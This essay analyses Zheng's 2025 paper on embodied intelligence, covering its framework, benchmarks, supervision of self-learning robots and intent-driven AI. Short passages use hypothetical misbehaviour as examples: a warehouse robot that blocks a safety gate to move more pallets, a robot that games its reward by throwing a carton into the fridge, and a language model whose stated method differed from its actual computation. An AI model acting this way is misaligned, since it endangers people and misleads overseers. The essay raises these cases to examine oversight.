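Zheng and his co-authors define embodied intelligence as a system that perceives and adapts to its surroundings through a physical body, and in this way comes to understand problems and behave intelligently. They think training on closed scenes, simulations or internet data leaves out the loop between what a machine does and what it learns. Their framework combines generative AI, representation learning, a world model and causal reasoning. To see how these could work together, suppose someone tells a household robot to put the milk back in the fridge.

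Generative AI turns the request into steps, such as finding the carton, gripping it, opening the door and setting it upright on a shelf. Zheng and his co-authors treat generative AI as the common interface between the machine, its users and its surroundings.

Representation learning reduces the raw sensor data to a few useful features. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, but the robot may need only a dozen, such as the position and tilt of the carton and whether its cap is on. The results of its actions, such as spills when the cap is off, help it learn which features matter.

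The world model predicts what each possible action would do. Zheng and his co-authors want the system to make this prediction before it moves. For a carton held between two fingers, friction has to support the weight:

2 × μ × grip ≥ weight

Here μ measures how well the fingers hold the surface. If the carton weighs 5 newtons (about half a litre of milk) and μ is 0.4, the grip must be at least 6.25 newtons. The world model might predict that the robot will drop the carton at 5 newtons, hold it at 8 and crush it at 30, so the robot chooses 8. A learned model wouldn't contain this equation, but it would have picked up something similar from experience.

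The carton slips anyway, and the robot needs causal reasoning to find out why. Because it slipped at a grip of 8 newtons, either it weighs more than 6.4 newtons or its surface is more slippery than the robot assumed. The robot grips with 15 newtons and lifts, and its wrist sensor measures a weight of 5 newtons. The robot's weight estimate was right, so μ must be below 5/16, or about 0.31. The cold carton has been standing in a warm room and is wet with condensation. A robot that learned only that 8 newtons fails on white cartons would squeeze even dry white cartons too hard and still drop a wet green bottle.

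Much of this comes from the 2017 survey. The world model serves the same purpose as the cognitive map, and causal models remain. Intuitive reasoning is no longer mentioned by name, and generative AI now proposes what to try, much as AlphaGo's policy network did.

The framework is more a list of components than a design. Zheng and his co-authors report no experiment with it and don't explain how a causal reasoner would correct a neural network with billions of weights. In the milk example, the hard step is thinking of condensation in the first place, which is another instance of the qualification problem.

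### The three-domain model

Zheng and his co-authors expect a new kind of large model to bring these parts together. This three-domain model would combine knowledge from the information domain (sensor data), the cognitive domain (reasoning and understanding) and the physical domain (carrying out actions) in one system. In their view, today's language models and multimodal models, which also handle images and sound, stay within the information domain and can't close the loop from perception to action in the real world. They compare the three-domain model to the brain combining sight, touch, hearing and language, and they expect it to be useful in self-driving cars and medicine.

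This account of current models is hard to reconcile with the paper's earlier description of RT-2, a 2023 Google model that takes in images and instructions and outputs robot movements. RT-2 generates a movement as a string of numbers, the way a language model generates words, and it can reason in steps about which object would serve as a tool. It therefore already combines perception, reasoning and action in some form.

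The three-domain model may still differ from RT-2, which chooses a movement without predicting what will follow and doesn't keep learning from the results as it works. If the three-domain model has to both predict and keep learning, it is a more ambitious goal, and nobody has fully reached it. Carnegie Endowment analysts Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer find in *Embodied AI* (2025) that neither China nor the West has built fully autonomous systems that rely on continuously updated world models.

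Zheng and his co-authors aren't consistent about whether their three-domain model exists. They call it still evolving and list it among the directions that China should fund, but elsewhere they group it with language models as a technology that already generalises extremely well because of its huge training data and many parameters. They give no architecture, training method or test result, so for now it is best read as a goal.

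### The case against pre-trained models

The paper contrasts embodied intelligence with the standard approach of recent years, which trains a network on a lot of unlabelled data and then adjusts it with a few labelled examples. Zheng and his co-authors write that systems built this way transfer badly to new tasks and work only in simple environments with tight constraints and few objects.

Zheng and his co-authors cite only the 2017 survey for this claim. The survey predates the Transformer, so it can't contain evidence about large pre-trained models. As a statement about software, the claim is wrong. Language models now write programs, solve research-level mathematics problems and summarise documents on almost any subject, and these tasks involve many objects. Later in the paper, Zheng and his co-authors credit the same models with exceptional powers of generalisation.

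The embodied alternative is also closer to the standard approach than they suggest. They propose training a large model in virtual environments so that it acquires common sense, then improving it in the particular place where it will work. This is also pre-training followed by adjustment, except that the data come from acting and learning continues after the machine starts work.

The criticism is much stronger as a statement about robots. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, told the World Robot Conference in Beijing on 20 August 2026 that embodied AI everywhere still generalises poorly. He said that with enough data and dedicated training, many models succeed nearly 100% of the time in a fixed scene, but their success rate drops markedly when the objects or surroundings change (Wu, 2026). The admission is credible because Wang sells robots and has an incentive to make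 them sound ready, though it is an executive's summary rather than a measurement.

Test results from 2025 support his view. LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks for robot arms, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and leading models had scored above 90% on it. When a harder version, LIBERO-Plus, changed details such as the camera angle and the arm's starting position, success rates fell from 95% to below 30%. On another version, LIBERO-PRO, models that had scored above 90% fell to zero. The winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, which had 50 long simulated household chores, scored 26%, even with credit for partly finished chores. Newer models have probably done better, but Wang was still describing the same weakness in the summer of 2026.

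The weakness is worse in long chores because errors compound. If a robot completes each step of a ten-step chore 99% of the time, it finishes the chore about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). If an unfamiliar kitchen lowers each step to 90%, it finishes only about 35% of the time. Wang would call it a real breakthrough if a robot could follow spoken instructions in any strange home and complete about 80% of everyday tasks. For ten-step chores, the robot would need to complete each step almost 98% of the time.

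These results support the complaint about new objects and places, but the systems that failed are embodied, or at least trained to control a body, so having a body evidently doesn't solve the problem. Moreover, much of robots' ability to generalise comes from the kind of pre-training that the paper criticises. Google reported that RT-2, which started from a model trained on images and text from the web, succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor RT-1. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed its model π0.5 tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Recordings of mobile robots doing such work made up only 2.4% of its training examples.

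Robot models may also be too small. Zhang Jianzhong, head of the chip company Moore Threads, said at the same conference that most Chinese embodied models have far fewer parameters than the early 100-billion-parameter language models, and that developers train many of them on a few dozen graphics processors or fewer (Yang and He (2026)). He expects the breakthrough to come from clusters of a thousand processors or more. His company sells such processors, so he has a commercial interest in this prediction. But if he is right about the size of current models, their failures are weak evidence about what pre-training can do for robots on a larger scale.

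### Less work for the supervisor

In 2017, Zheng and his co-authors made a person a permanent part of the system, to judge the cases the machine was unsure of. In the 2025 paper, a person mostly gives the machine its task, in words or pictures. The model interprets the request, reasons about it and makes a decision, and the robot acts, with no step for referring doubtful cases back to a person.

The term "hybrid-augmented intelligence" appears in the paper only in the title of a 2017 survey in the references, although Zheng directs a national laboratory named after it. The paper also leaves out the claim that machines can't completely replace people. It still describes working with people favourably, with phrases such as "human-machine symbiosis" and support for manufacturing centred on people. But its examples include groups of industrial robots that run a production process by themselves,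 and drones and ground robots that cooperate in a disaster area. The paper describes people correcting the machine only in training, where human intervention helps a robot apply what it learned in simulation to the real world.

The goal has also changed slightly, from making machines learn and think like human beings in 2017 to making them "think and act" like human beings in 2025. Zheng and his co-authors also want systems with a greater capacity to "evolve" by themselves, and they see AI becoming more widespread, autonomous and cooperative.

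This need not mean that Zheng has changed his mind. The robot in the paper perceives, learns and adapts by itself, but nothing suggests that it should choose its own purposes. There is also less reason to discuss a doctor reading scans in a survey of robots. Still, a rule for handing over control would be useful when a person shares a house with a robot, and Zheng and his co-authors had proposed one for driving in 2017. Its omission suggests that he no longer sees a permanent supervisor as essential to every design.

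A machine that keeps learning on the job is also harder to supervise. If a robot learns from every errand, testing it on Monday gives little indication of how it will behave on Friday. Hannas and colleagues see an advantage of embodied AI in networked machines' ability to share what they learn in real time, but the same network could also spread mistakes. If one robot wrongly concludes that all white cartons need a grip of 30 newtons, robots in 10,000 kitchens could be crushing milk cartons by the evening. Zheng and his co-authors don't discuss how anyone would check such updates.

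### The black box and the proposed remedy

The paper contains the most specific warning about control that Zheng has put his name to. Language models and multimodal models make robots more capable, but they also make decisions opaque and behaviour difficult to predict. This matters more for a robot than for a chatbot because the robot acts in real time in an open physical world. Zheng and his co-authors attribute these problems to a lack of causal understanding. They write that current models have no mechanism for grasping how perception, knowledge and behaviour cause one another, so the models can choose badly or behave abnormally, which makes it harder to develop embodied intelligence in a controllable way. They call causal reasoning backed by knowledge of the world a key precondition for safe and stable operation.

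The same authors claim elsewhere that combining large models with embodied intelligence will make a robot's behaviour easier to explain and control. They don't reconcile the two passages. Perhaps a robot that states its plan in words is easier to follow than one that doesn't, even if its network remains opaque.

Causal reasoning would help with one kind of failure. If the milk robot holds an explicit belief that the carton is wet, an engineer can read, check and correct that belief, which isn't possible with a purely learned habit of squeezing harder. Causal reasoning is a less convincing remedy for other failures. Suppose a warehouse robot has to move as many pallets as possible. It learns that the line stops when someone opens the safety gate, so it parks a pallet in front of the gate. Its causal model is accurate but its goal is flawed, so a better understanding of causes only helps it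 pursue that goal more effectively.

The paper's other suggestions on transparency are brief. It recommends combining causal modelling with pictures of a model's attention, which show the parts of the input the model weighted most. Such pictures can show that a robot was looking at the wrong object, but not why it acted as it did. The paper also mentions aligning models with human values so that their output follows ethical norms, but that passage is about text and images, not a robot's physical actions.

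The paper doesn't mention catastrophic risk, whether from machines that resist correction or escape control or from people who use robots to kill. Defence comes up once, as a strategic field in which embodied intelligence has become a core need. The section called "risks" covers only ways China could fall behind, such as weak basic research, immature open-source platforms, short-sighted industrial planning and a poor system for assessing scientists. Zheng and his co-authors wrote this a few weeks after Xi had called AI's dangers unprecedented. The omission is weak evidence about what Zheng fears privately, because the Academy had commissioned a development strategy, but it counts against the idea that he is a leading voice on catastrophic risk.

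### Advice to the state

Zheng and his co-authors want the state to strengthen its national laboratories and build a national innovation centre for embodied intelligence. They ask for steady funding of basic research and for assessment by original results rather than short-term returns. They also want shared computing power and data, and open-source platforms under China's own control, so that Chinese developers don't depend on the American code-sharing site GitHub, whose terms Zheng and his co-authors call overbearing. They want industry to follow the example of DeepSeek, which publishes its core models and, in their view, protects its key products.

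The call for patience sounds like Zheng, who had complained before that pressure to publish made research less ambitious. Here he and his co-authors criticise projects that have small budgets and short deadlines but must still show quick results. Zheng also stands to benefit from the advice, since following it would strengthen laboratories like his own.

Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer warn that Chinese provinces may duplicate one another's work on embodied AI, and Zheng and his co-authors likewise complain of scattered resources and duplicated projects. Both groups also see a problem with data. Zheng and his co-authors call high-quality data for robots severely scarce, yet on the same page they describe China's data as a very clear advantage. Both claims can be true, because factories, cars and hospitals record a great deal, but a robot needs recordings that match what it sensed with what it did.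 Chinese institutions and companies also keep much of their data to themselves.

The industrial figures need to be treated with caution. The paper expects the world market for humanoid robots to pass $50 billion in 2025, the same figure it gives for all industrial robots, and credits both to the International Federation of Robotics. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer describe an industry still mostly in research, small batches and pilot projects. They single out an order worth about $35 million for the Chinese company UBTech, and it would take more than 1,400 orders of that size to reach $50 billion.

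### Intent and general AI

The paper's one direct statement on general AI describes joining generative AI, including language models and the three-domain model, to embodied intelligence as "one of the effective ways" towards it. This allows for other ways and gives no date. It also makes language models a necessary part of this route, so Zheng doesn't regard them as a dead end. The English abstract by the Xi'an Jiaotong University team may give readers a stronger impression, because it calls embodied intelligence "a dominant way" to reach the goal of AI, where the Chinese has "one of the key paths".

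According to Song and Chen (2025), in *WAIC2025*, Zheng divided the development of AI into four stages at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. In the first, people wrote knowledge and rules into machines. In the second, they chose by hand the features machines would learn from. In the third, the present stage of deep learning, machines learn directly from raw data and labels. In the fourth, "intent-driven intelligence", a machine will take tasks and goals from people, perceive and understand the world as people do, and so achieve general AI.

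This is the clearest statement of what Zheng means by general AI, which is a machine that has human-like understanding but gets its goals from people. This definition fits his 2016 demand for human control and his 2017 view that people are the final judges of a machine's results. His description of the present stage is less accurate, since language models learn mostly from unlabeled text.

On 21 August he gave a talk at Tsinghua University on concept generation and intent-driven intelligence. The host centre's newsletter reports that he analysed structural limits of the model-driven approach and proposed a four-step bridge of semantic anchoring, concept generation and learning, intent modelling and value alignment. It doesn't explain the steps, but the milk errand suggests a plausible reading. The robot would tie the word "milk" to the carton on the table, form the concept of food that spoils,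 work out that the person wants the milk to stay fresh, and keep its actions within what that person would accept. If the fridge had broken down, a robot that understood the intent would tell somebody instead of following the instruction and putting the milk in a warm fridge.

One of his examples was a lunar robot. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so a correction from Earth arrives at least 2.6 seconds after the event it responds to. The operator can't guide every movement, so the robot has to work from the operator's purpose.

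Zheng then developed the idea in an article he wrote alone, *Intent-Driven Embodied Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that most embodied AI is "correlation-driven" and relies on implicit objectives, task-specific rewards or instructions in a prompt. It rarely represents intent explicitly, which he thinks weakens causal coherence, consistency over long tasks and value alignment. For example, a robot rewarded for getting a carton into the fridge might learn to throw it in sideways.

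An explicit intent would improve human control if it were accurate, because a person could read "keep the milk fresh" and object before the robot moved. But a network would have to infer the intent, and it could be wrong with high confidence. It could also state one intent while something else determined its behaviour. Researchers have found a language model that described adding numbers by the schoolbook method when its network had computed the sum another way. Zheng's idea therefore needs a test of whether the stated intent determines what the machine does.

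### Zheng among other Chinese scientists

Zheng's interest in embodied intelligence is common in China. The government's annual work report mentioned the subject for the first time in March 2025, and at the Shanghai conference where he spoke, the head of the Chinese company SenseTime also traced human intelligence to exploring the physical world (SenseTime's *A Decade of AI Evolution*). Hannas and colleagues quote a number of prominent Chinese scientists on embodied intelligence, but not Zheng. His university isn't among the dozen Chinese institutions with the most papers on it, though it is one of eight that plan to offer a degree in it. His claim is more modest than those of some of the scientists they quote.

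| Scientist | Position on embodiment |
|---|---|
| Tan Tieniu, Chinese Academy of Sciences | "The only way" for AI to develop sustainably |
| Wang Yequan and Sun Aixin | An essential route to general AI, or even part of its definition |
| Zhang Bo, Tsinghua University | Will push AI to the higher level of general AI |
| Huang Tiejun, Peking University | One of three routes, beside models built on big data and brain emulation |
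| Wu Zhaohui, former vice-minister of science | One of several routes, which include human-machine hybrid intelligence |
| Zheng | Joined to generative AI, one of the effective ways |

Wu's view is the closest to Zheng's older work, since he still counts hybrid intelligence as a separate route to general AI. Huang has suggested that embodied AI could fully surpass human abilities by 2045. Hannas and colleagues say that embodiment won't automatically lead to general AI, and that much of this research may only produce more useful robots.

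Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer write that Beijing hopes embodied AI will bring economic growth, help with an ageing population, military strength, an advantage in world trade and general AI. All five appear in Zheng's paper, but it has only one sentence on general AI and several pages on factories. He and his co-authors write mainly as advisers on industry.

Zheng's views contrast most sharply with those of Zhu Songchun, who heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In a January 2025 interview (Yuan (2025), in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*), Zhu rejected the idea that general AI is just big data, big computing power and large models. He prefers "small data, big tasks" and thinks China should stop following American fashions. He also wants machines to share people's ways of reasoning and respond to the values behind a request. Zheng would agree with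 much of this. But Zhu mocks the 2023 rush of Chinese companies to build language models, while Zheng and his co-authors celebrate DeepSeek and base their route to general AI on large models.

Zheng and Zhu differ most on who decides what a machine does. Zhu requires a general AI to handle an unlimited range of tasks, find tasks for itself ("seeing what needs to be done") and make decisions driven by its own values. Zheng's machine works on tasks and goals that people set. In the kitchen, Zhu's robot would notice the milk and put it away unasked, which helps unless the owner was warming it for baking. Zhu would address this problem by giving the machine good values and testing them. His institute's Tong Test, modelled on tests of infant development, scores values as well as abilities. Zheng's approach avoids some unwanted help but depends more on people giving sensible instructions, and he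 has proposed no comparable test.

The translator of Zhu's interview notes that Chinese writers usually use 通用人工智能 to mean AI with broad abilities, not AI that resembles human thinking. Zheng's Shanghai definition, a machine that perceives and understands as people do, is closer to the second meaning. If broad ability is enough, today's language models are much nearer the goal than he implies.

Geoffrey Hinton, who spoke at the same Shanghai forum as Zheng, argued that language models understand language in essentially the way people do. He compared words to building blocks that change shape to fit their neighbours. If he is right, text already carries much of the understanding that Zheng wants machines to get from a body. Hannas and colleagues quote the neuroscientist Max Riesenhuber, who takes the opposite view, that a language model has to infer the meaning of words from other words and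 so easily misinterprets them.

Embodiment is also less distinctive if it includes simulations. Hannas and colleagues note that Chinese researchers use the word for virtual bodies as well as physical ones. According to Zhang Jianzhong, the practical reason is that real robots are expensive, wear out and can't practise in parallel by the thousand. A robot that learns mostly in a simulator isn't so different from a language model that learns by trial and error on a virtual computer.

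The dispute is therefore about where a robot's general ability comes from. If a large pre-trained model needs only a little robot data to pass Wang's test of 80% success in any unfamiliar home, most of its intelligence will have been learned without a body. If such models keep failing when somebody moves the furniture, and improve only with long physical practice, Zheng will have been right that machines must learn by acting. So far, much of the progress has come from pre-training, but most of the failures have been in physical work.
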